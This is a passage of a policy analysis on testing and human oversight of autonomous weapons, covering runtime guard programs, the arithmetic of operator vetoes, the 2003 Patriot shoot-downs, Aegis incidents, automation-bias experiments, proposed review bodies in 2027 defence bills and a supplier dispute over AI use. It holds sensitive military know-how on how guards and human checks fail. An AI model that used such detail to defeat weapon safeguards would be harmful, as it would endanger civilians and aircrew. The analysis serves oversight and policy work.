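Experts can also look for dangerous interactions on paper. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they draw the people, software and machinery as a set of controllers, then ask what would happen if each command came too early, too late or not at all. The American guidebook includes a 2023 study by Bowers and Thomas of an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The team analysed the aircraft after the mandatory airworthiness and safety checks but before the flight tests. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some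 handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and a manoeuvre meant to make one handover safe might have been unsafe.

This is good evidence that the standard checks can miss a lot, but weaker evidence about weapons, because the analysis covered the safety of one aircraft's flight tests and not its choice of targets. The 50 issues were possible causes of accidents rather than observed failures. The method gives no probabilities and depends heavily on the experts who use it, so it can help testers decide what to try but cannot replace trials.

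### Keeping a weapon within its tested conditions

Human control can compensate for limited tests when commanders keep combat launches within the conditions that testers covered. If commanders cut the share of radar-hunting weapons they launch into untested conditions from 10% to 1%, the highest failure rate consistent with 299 clean trials falls from 11% to 2%, without another test flight. Partly for this reason, British officials require limits in JSP 936 on where or when a system operates, or what it does. These limits make the remaining risk easier to quantify.

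Engineers can build some of these limits into the weapon through "runtime assurance", in which a separate guard program monitors the autonomous software and overrides it when necessary. The radar hunter's guard could block any dive outside the search area, after forty minutes, or when the munition's estimate of its position was too uncertain. Testers can check a few fixed rules much more thoroughly than a neural network. The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the autonomous software if the weapon carries a validated guard. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) considers some of the safety risks of AI difficult to quantify, and says it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the system around the AI.

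A guard can enforce only what it can measure. It can enforce a time limit, but it cannot detect that the enemy has introduced a new decoy, and its limit on area is only as reliable as the munition's navigation. Engineers also have to test the guard itself and decide how cautious to make it, since one that intervenes too readily will stop attacks that would have gone well.

People have to watch for changes that a guard cannot detect. Before launch, a commander can ask whether ferries in the area have new radars, whether the enemy has changed its decoys, and whether the munitions carry the software version that testers flew. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected 565 such questions in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, written for the research organisation CNA. Buyers can turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist. Some concern whether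 a mission's length or area would invalidate the risk assessment made beforehand. The answers should stop a launch more often when the weapon was tested in a narrower range of conditions.

After launch, the crew can keep the munition within the tested conditions only if they can tell when it is leaving those conditions. They may see on a map that it has drifted towards a village, but an unfamiliar signal is harder to spot because the software may report a confident match even if the signal resembles nothing in the tests. DoD Manual 5000.101 therefore requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions when it goes beyond its expected performance limits, and whether they can react to unexpected behaviour in time. Designers could add a warning for unfamiliar signals. If crews in trials miss the warning or cannot act on it within eight seconds, the air force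 needs to test the munition in a wider range of conditions or set tighter limits before launch.

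## Whether operators improve results

Operators can make up for gaps in testing only if they stop the attacks that should be stopped. An operator with a veto can let a wrong attack go ahead or block a valid one. How often operators make either mistake depends heavily on choices others made before the unit received the weapon, including the mode it starts in, what its display shows, how long it waits for a veto and how its crew trains. ARI argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded.

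### What a veto costs

Suppose a weapon selects targets in 1,000 engagements and chooses wrongly in 2% of them, so 20 of its proposed attacks are wrong and 980 are valid. An operator who catches half of the errors and vetoes 5% of the valid attacks prevents 10 wrong attacks and blocks 49 valid ones. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.2%, the same operator prevents one wrong attack and blocks about 50 valid ones.

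Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad each mistake is. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator catches, and v the share of valid attacks that the operator wrongly vetoes. Let H be the harm from a wrong attack and B the harm from blocking a valid one. The operator improves results when

e × c × H > (1 − e) × v × B

At a 2% error rate, the veto is justified only if a wrong attack is at least 4.9 times as harmful as blocking a valid one. At 0.2%, the ratio rises to about 50.

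The radar hunter could meet even the higher figure, because a wrong attack might kill a ferry's crew, while a blocked attack often means only that the air force has to try again. But if a gun is defending a barracks against missiles, one mistaken veto could kill everyone inside. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to be more lenient with supervised defensive weapons, although the ability to veto matters more if the gun might hit an airliner.

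The condition also shows that an operator has to be able to tell bad attacks from good ones. Someone who vetoes 5% of all attacks at random would, at a 2% error rate, block 49 valid attacks for each wrong one prevented. (The calculation covers results only. People who value the freedom not to shoot want an operator for other reasons.)

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The best-documented evidence about operators comes from Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

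The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 am on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar indicated that a radar-homing anti-radiation missile was coming straight at the battery. The crew sent a "friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

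The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path matched the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. That description was very broad because programmers had based it on the many such missiles available worldwide. The inquiry board thought they should have based it on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had also failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit.

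The crew's query added little protection, because the computer already counted a missing reply among the signs of a hostile missile. The crew needed evidence from a different source and had almost none. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The board lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, by which it means this isolation, not automatic firing.

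US Central Command gave more weight to the aircraft's equipment. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

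Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but crews put their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

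The military investigation gave a different account. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it found that two batteries mistook the jet for an incoming missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The published summary gave no more detail. It came out more than 20 months after the accident, according to a Washington Post story kept by the AI Incident Database. Hawley maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight.

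If Hawley's account is right, the commanders had added a human step without making sure that the person taking that step knew its effect. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would not have fired anything. In the Tornado's case, by contrast, a person did decide to shoot, and a further approval by the same crew with the same information would probably not have saved the aircraft.

### What exercises had shown and what changed

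The faults behind the shoot-downs were already known. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the defense secretary, found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Hawley adds that some operational tests after the 1991 Gulf War had produced the same kinds of incident as the 2003 war. Hawley had also warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. An investigator who read it after the shoot-downs said it had predicted everything that happened.

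Testers had found important weaknesses, but the Army went to war without fixing them. This suggests that better tests would not have protected the aircrew unless someone also had the authority and the will to act on the results.

The tests and exercises may have seemed less alarming because Patriot did its main job well. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With about 60 batteries in operation, the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At three million observations, a false alarm rate of one in a million would produce three false alarms. The board considered the largely automatic procedures suitable for a heavy missile attack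 but poorly suited to this war.

It recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the friend-or-foe system. The British inquiry's reviewer asked for a friend-or-foe check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

The most drastic change came during the war, after the second shoot-down. The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for authorisation to be obtained, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. By luck, no more missiles came. The order raised v in the veto calculation to nearly 100% for the fastest targets.

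The Army later added oversight to its engagement decisions, included similar incidents in training, and taught crews how to query the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley judged these changes incomplete because training had not become substantially longer and similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

### Mode, display, time and training

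The Army changed Patriot's default mode without having to redesign the weapon. Patriot's engineers had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. The automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use this mode. The weapon's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War made the Army more confident, and by 2002 official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University study.

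ARI's argument therefore needs to be qualified, because an army can reduce its operators' control long after fielding a weapon. An approval could guard against this by specifying the default mode and requiring a new review if anyone changes it. For the radar hunter, switching the default from "wait for approval" to "attack unless stopped" would be a bigger change than many software updates, even if it only meant editing one line in a manual.

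The information on the display determines whether the operator can disagree with the machine for a good reason. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol that gave the computer's conclusion. A radar-hunting weapon that shows its crew "military radar, 95% match" would have the same weakness. The crew could catch more errors if the screen also showed the positions that civilian ships broadcast, because a match in the middle of a ferry route would look suspicious regardless of the match percentage.

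More **time** helps if something useful happens while the operator waits. If the Patriot crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. The radar hunter's designers face a milder version of this choice. Suppose its crew catch 20% of wrong attacks with eight seconds to decide and 60% with thirty-eight seconds, but the extra thirty seconds let 5% of the enemy radars switch off and escape. In 1,000 attacks at a 2% error rate, the extra time would prevent eight more wrong attacks and lose 49 valid ones, or about six for each error prevented.

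Long waits between decisions cause a different problem. In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are very poor at monitoring a machine for long periods, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening before they can intervene sensibly.

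**Training and staffing** affect whether operators use the controls they have. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered general threats but not how to recognize false alarms. After the 1991 war, the Army had also reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley concludes that an inadequately trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system". For about twenty years, officials had confidently declared that such weapons met a requirement for "positive human control", even though there was sometimes little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

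That experience should worry anyone who relies on the newer phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Hawley also thinks the Pentagon usually tests crews and machines together too late. Good interaction between people and automation follows few fixed rules, so designers have to find it by trial and error with prototypes and expert users.

### Aegis and its limits as a model

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, can also find, identify and engage aircraft and missiles without human input, but the Navy runs it differently. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use their systems.

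| | Patriot before the 2003 shoot-downs | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic functions | One mode for identifying tracks and one for engaging them | Several identification functions that crews can switch on separately, plus an automatic firing mode |
| Usual practice | Automatic engagement as the default | A preference for human decisions |
| Staffing and training | Rote drills that encouraged trust in the system | Several qualified sailors help to identify each track, and manuals warn that equipment may fail |

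Sailors can identify a track by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode, so they keep practising the skill they would need to catch an error. Separate switches also let a ship automate the tedious work of clearing false tracks while people decide what to shoot. Both features seem worth copying. With the radar hunter, the software would search while crews regularly classified signals themselves.

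However, a crew that doubts its equipment is not necessarily cautious about shooting. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the friend-or-foe equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible onto an unidentified contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A crew following that rule could have made the same mistake as the Patriot crew in Kuwait.

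The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is a still more serious counterexample. The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down the airliner during a fight with Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. On this account, the crew overruled a correct identification, and far more people died than in the two Patriot errors.

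The crew may not deserve all the blame, because correct data inside a computer does not help a crew much if the computer's designers misunderstood how people would use it in battle. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the *Vincennes* as one of four cases to support a theory that traces military accidents to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on for so long.

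In December 2024, a month after the Georgetown study appeared, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, accidentally shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed a second jet. The aircrew survived. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

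Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a 152-page investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the Navy also blamed a lack of "forceful backup" and of training with the rest of the carrier group. Investigators called the commander's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor justified", according to Militarnyi. Involving several people in a decision therefore gives little protection if they have not trained together or do not challenge a mistake.

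These cases do not show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's produces fewer errors. The Georgetown study gives no error rates for either, and the two systems work in different surroundings. Accidents are also a skewed sample, because when an operator vetoes a wrong attack there is no wreckage and usually no public inquiry. Patriot crews in the 1991 war reported several close calls with friendly aircraft, but nobody seems to have published a count of errors operators caught. Newer incidents add little evidence so far. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, mentions three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026, but not what part automation played.

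### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure what accident reports leave out. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries identify military aircraft as friendly or enemy by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right in half of the conditions that included it and wrong in the other half.

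People changed 23% of their answers. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was about 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. Willingness to defer to a machine seems to rise with a little familiarity and fall with a lot. A short introductory course might therefore leave operators more trusting than no course, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

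A changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, since much of the advice was correct. The participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a second opinion, so some of the apparent bias may have been reasonable.

In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 officer cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age, sex,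 AI background and practice scores.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. If trained crews behave in the same way, telling them where a weapon has passed its tests and where it has not could improve their vetoes with little effort.

It is uncertain how much of the difference came from military education. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become common. The cadets also had higher practice scores, 77% against 52%. The statistical adjustment accounts for these scores but cannot rule out other differences between people who choose West Point and people who don't.

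The study also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be alarming in a crew, but this figure is probably too high. The total seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change. Counting every easier round with AI advice would give about 524 trials from the cadets (236 people, five rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions), which is close to the 516 that the study counted.

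Both experiments tested targeting software that advises a person, not autonomous weapons. The participants gave their own answer first, and a wrong suggestion had no effect unless they acted on it. With an operator-supervised weapon, the typical failure is an error of omission, failing to stop a wrong attack, which the West Point study could not measure. An operator who has not formed an independent view before seeing the machine's choice might do worse than the cadets. The 2003 shoot-downs involved real weapons and trained crews, but they are only two events.

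Kahn and colleagues describe the West Point results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The participants were cadets, not operators, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often trained crews catch an autonomous weapon's errors. Some earlier studies surveyed American military samples about their trust in AI, but survey answers do not show how people behave when they have eight seconds to decide.

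### When the machine is nearly always right

The veto calculation optimistically assumed that the operator still catches half of the errors after engineers have made the weapon ten times more reliable. In a 2016 review quoted in the West Point study, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Hawley observes that long periods of success make operators complacent and less likely to carry out checks.

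When errors are rare, operators also get less practice at catching them. Someone who supervises ten engagements a month will see an error about every five months if the machine errs 2% of the time, but about once in four years if it errs 0.2% of the time. At the lower rate, many operators would change jobs before seeing one. The table shows what could happen in 1,000 engagements.

| Machine and operator | Wrong attacks prevented | Valid attacks blocked | Blocked for each one prevented |
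|---|---|---|---|
| 2% errors; operator catches half and vetoes 5% of valid attacks | 10 | 49 | 5 |
| 0.2% errors; same operator | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2% errors; operator catches a tenth and still vetoes 5% | 0.2 | 50 | 250 |
| 0.2% errors; operator catches a tenth and vetoes 1% | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |

In the third case, a wrong attack would have to be 250 times as harmful as blocking a valid one to justify the veto. The fourth case may be more realistic, because an operator who trusts the machine will probably veto fewer attacks of every kind. The trade-off is then no worse than in the second case, but the operator has little effect either way, so an official would be wrong to count the operator as a major safeguard.

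The air force might do better by asking for human judgement less often. Suppose the radar hunter's software has a 0.2% error rate and marks 10% of its targets as uncertain, and these include 80% of its errors. An operator reviews only the marked targets, catching half of the errors and vetoing 5% of the valid attacks. For every 1,000 targets, this operator would prevent 0.8 wrong attacks and block about five valid ones. That is nearly as many errors caught as when the original operator reviewed everything, with a tenth as many valid attacks blocked. The operator would also have more time for each decision, and errors would make up a larger share of the targets reviewed.

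This arrangement is weak because it depends on the software detecting its own uncertainty. Patriot's computer gave the Tornado a definite label because the aircraft met all the criteria for that label. A better rule would also send a target to the operator when independent evidence conflicts with the software's classification, however high its confidence score. For example, the operator would review a military signature detected on a known ferry route.

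To find out what its operators contribute, the air force would have to measure how often they catch errors and how often they veto engagements by mistake. Testers can plant errors in trials, but crews who know that errors are common will watch more carefully than they would in service. At a realistic rate of one error in 500 engagements, testers would need 50,000 engagements to give crews 100 errors to catch. They could run that many only in simulators, which Hawley considers poor preparation for the extreme situations where people most need to intervene.

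## Who should review, and with what power

Patriot's history suggests that even good tests protect no one unless a reviewer can require action on the results. Proposed reviewers range from a committee of Pentagon officials to an international agency. In 2026, members of Congress proposed several in competing bills, and an AI company tried to impose its own limits.

### A board of officials

The existing senior review gives each of three top officials a veto. They can see all classified information about a weapon and order a redesign. Unlike test engineers, they also have the authority to weigh the danger of a faulty radar-hunting weapon against the danger to pilots who would otherwise have to fly within range of the radars. However, all three serve under a defense secretary who may want the weapon quickly, and the official in charge of purchasing has one of the votes before fielding.

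Such officials also have little time. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). The vice chairman also votes in both senior reviews. The committee has to meet only once every three months and has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues fear that its members will hand the work to subordinates with less authority. At the end of June, no public document showed whether the committee existed.

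A weapons review board would have far more work if it had to repeat its review after every substantial change. If thirty programmes each made one such change every three months, the board would face 120 repeat reviews a year, more than two a week. Its members would have to rely on their staff's summaries or decide that very few changes are "substantial".

### A tester with the power to refuse

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682), which covers autonomous weapons that can work without human supervision. Under the bill, the Pentagon could not field such a weapon until its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified it. The director currently approves test plans and reports on the results but cannot block a weapon from being fielded. The bill contains no waiver for urgent need.

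In every review, an independent "red team" would attack the weapon with jamming, false navigation signals and disrupted communications. The director would then have to certify that the weapon met the department's reliability standards. Any significant software update or change in the operating environment would require new tests. The bill does not define "significant", which leaves much the same uncertainty as the directive's use of "substantial".

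The director would also have to certify that the weapon allows for "ultimate human responsibility". Kelly defines this as informed human agency, including the ability to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force "when appropriate given system design", a qualification that occurs four times in the bill. The maker of a munition with no abort link could argue that supervision is not appropriate for a weapon designed to fight through jamming, and the director would have to accept or reject that argument. A test office is well placed to measure how often crews stop a wrong attack in time, but has no special competence to decide how often they should be able to do so.

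The bill could also miss some weapons that now need senior review. A weapon that hunts radars and attacks unless its crew aborts has human supervision, so its makers could say it needs no certificate. But if it can continue after losing its link to the crew, it can operate unsupervised and presumably needs one.

Certifying weapons might also make the test office less impartial, because a director who has certified a munition has a reason to play down later reports that it fails. The United States deals with this problem in aviation by having one agency certify airliners and another investigate crashes. Kelly's bill would likewise have someone other than the director collect incident reports, but it would give the job to the defense secretary, who may have an even greater stake in the weapon's success.

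### Reports from crews

Kelly would require the Pentagon to test operators regularly on identifying targets by hand, so they could still work if the automation failed. Crews would retrain after software updates and practise with jammed communications and no satellite navigation. They could also report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its display "without fear of reprisal". This protection matters because a junior operator may be the only person who has seen a fault and may have to report it to a commander who wants to keep using the weapon.

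These reports would help fill a central repository of failures, near misses and unexpected behaviour, including cases where a weapon chose a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. The public record on Patriot lacks this information.

Analysts could still overestimate the share of errors that crews catch, because nobody would report wrong strikes that nobody observed. Suppose crews report forty wrong choices by the radar hunter, thirty of which they stopped. The share calculated from those reports would be 75%, but the true share would be 30% if there were another sixty wrong strikes that nobody observed.

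The bill tells the secretary to copy aviation's reporting systems where feasible. In the United States, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, because pilots hesitate to report mistakes to an agency that can punish them. A repository outside the chain of command would have the same advantage. Kelly would require the Pentagon to share the lessons internally and brief Congress in secret twice a year. The public would see the test office's standards for AI in autonomous weapons within 18 months, but not the incident reports.

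### Review in the 2027 defence act

Kelly's bill is one of several that contributed to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defence policy. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Kelly had added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate's version. According to Liang, most of the text on autonomous weapons follows another bill, by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but it also includes substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text.

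The Senate Armed Services Committee says the resulting text would write the Pentagon's review process into law, with standards for human judgement, testing requirements, prohibited uses and an incident repository. The test director would have to ensure that weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. But the text builds on the existing review, in which senior officials make the decision, so it seems to give the director less power than Kelly's original bill did. It also forbids using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

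The House took a lighter approach in its June committee version, which would require the Pentagon to revise its own directive within a year. The revised directive would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force, but the Pentagon would decide most of its other contents.

The House went further in one respect: its version would extend the policy to AI that helps plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the Pentagon had used such software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. A human planning staff has built-in checks because it includes many kinds of specialist, while an AI planner's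 reasoning is almost impossible to follow. The wider scope would help when one office buys the radar hunter and another buys the program that gives it targets, because a single policy would cover both.

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. If both kinds of weapon faced similar scrutiny, developers would gain less by adding a token approval button to avoid review.

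The Senate's and House's approaches differ mainly in who can change the rules later. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive, although the 2024 defense act requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of doing so. Only Congress can change a law. Putting the review in law protects it from a secretary who finds it inconvenient, but may also preserve rules that no longer make sense. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

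Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules should expire after a year or two so that Congress has to revisit them. This would keep the rules up to date, but they would lapse if Congress could not agree on a replacement. It might be safer for permanent law to contain the duties to obtain approval, keep records and report failures, and for the directive to set technical thresholds. Congress would also have to decide how to handle waivers, which the Senate's June text does not directly address. The existing notices to Congress include how long a waiver should last, and Basumallik and colleagues want another notice if it runs longer.

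The act was not yet law on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its June bill and the one the House had passed in July. The House released a version too, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had unresolved differences. The provisions above come from the June drafts, and the final act may change or omit them.

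The House has kept section 212 of its defense bill and appears to have expanded it. In June, the section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) concerned only the test director's deputies. In December, its heading in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also included the "availability of annual reports". The addition could reverse the Pentagon's removal of the test office's reports from its website.

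### A command that tests its own weapons

Section 917 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's June version of the act, would provide for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Its commander would become the main authority for operational tests of these systems, according to PRIA's summary of the bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The commander could also buy limited amounts of test and prototype equipment, in contracts of up to $20 million each. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would serve a similar purpose.

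The command would have specialists who knew the weapons, and it could pass a crew's complaint to testers the same day. Its own people would suffer if a munition failed to destroy the radars that threaten them, so it would have good reason to look for such failures. It would have less reason to look for unintended engagements, which mostly hurt people outside the command. A commander who has promised results with autonomous weapons may also dislike a test that delays them.

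The $20 million cap on contracts would limit what the command could learn from any one purchase. At $100,000 each, that buys 200 radar hunters, too few for the 299 flights without a wrong attack needed to show a wrong-attack rate below 1%. The command could sign more contracts or test the receiver separately. But it would be wise to let the independent test director approve its test plans and see the raw data, so that the command could not stop after 200 encouraging flights and claim to have shown that the rate was below 1%.

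### Outside members and international bodies

A government could also bring outsiders into its own reviews. For example, the panel that reviews the radar hunter could have seven members, including three security-cleared engineers and lawyers from outside the armed forces. The panel could file its findings with the ICRC, which has long experience of working confidentially with governments. ICRC delegates already visit prisoners of war and report privately to the authorities holding them.

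Lodging the findings with the ICRC would create a record that the government could not secretly change, though it would not let the ICRC stop a weapon. If the panel had approved the radar hunter only for open country and the ICRC later learned of strikes in a port, the ICRC could raise the matter in private. A government unwilling to share the document could instead lodge a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text that changes if anyone alters a word. If the government later handed over the findings, the fingerprint would show whether they were the original ones, but until then the ICRC would learn nothing from it.

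The ICRC might reasonably refuse to take part if governments could present the deposit as its approval. The panel's outside members would also depend on the government for their clearances and could lose access for being difficult, which would make the panel less independent than it looks. Fixed terms and a right to lodge a dissenting opinion would help.

States could begin cooperating by agreeing on how to report a weapon's test results. Reports might include the number of independent trials, the test conditions, the software version and how many planted errors the crews caught. A country that bought the radar hunter could then use the seller's evidence in its own legal review without guessing what "extensively tested" meant.

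Accepting another country's certificate requires more trust. In civil aviation, an agency of the United Nations sets common standards and audits national regulators, which certify the aircraft. About thirty countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, but only up to a modest level of scrutiny. Governments are unlikely to trust one another's certificates more when the software chooses targets.

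A technical body with inspectors would face Trabucco's problem that algorithms leave few traces to inspect. A government could show the inspectors one version of the software and field another. The body might be more useful as a neutral investigator of accidents or a tester of weapons that states chose to submit. It could not block a weapon unless states gave it that power by treaty, and the CCW group will not recommend whether to have a binding protocol until 2028.

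### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their products. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Liang writes that the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

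The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. The Pentagon held that limits on how forces use the technology they buy should come from the law, not from the supplier. Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January also put great weight on speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that a model does not always behave as its makers and users intend.

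Both positions have merit. A developer knows its model's faults better than most officials do, and nobody should have to sell a product for a purpose it cannot safely serve. But voters cannot remove a company's managers, and a military that relies on a model needs to know that the supplier will not change the rules during a war. President Trump sided with the government on this point in his June memorandum.

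A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" would be agreeing to less if Congress wrote human control into law. The directive requires appropriate human judgement, but it is only policy, so a use that broke it might still be lawful. The Senate's text, if enacted, would make unlawful any weapon that gave its operators no adequate way to exercise judgement, so "any lawful use" would not cover such a weapon. Anthropic would then have less need for a condition of its own.

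A supplier's refusal is quick but easy to get around. If four companies offer similar models and one refuses, the Pentagon can buy from the other three. The refusing company also can't easily check what happens on a classified network. Its main influence may come from making a disagreement public. Liang attributes the wave of Senate bills to growing unease about the administration's changes to its AI policies, and the dispute with Anthropic was the most visible result of those changes.

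### The forms compared

The table lists what each reviewer could do. The entries for the two houses of Congress refer to their June texts. The entries for the mixed panel and the international body describe possible powers, since their actual powers would depend on the states that created them.

| Reviewer | Independence | What triggers review | Power to block fielding | What it publishes | What it asks of operators |
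|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of officials, as now | Outside the programme but under the secretary | A new autonomous weapon or a substantial change | Yes, unless waived | Reports to Congress only | Training and a chance to exercise appropriate judgement |
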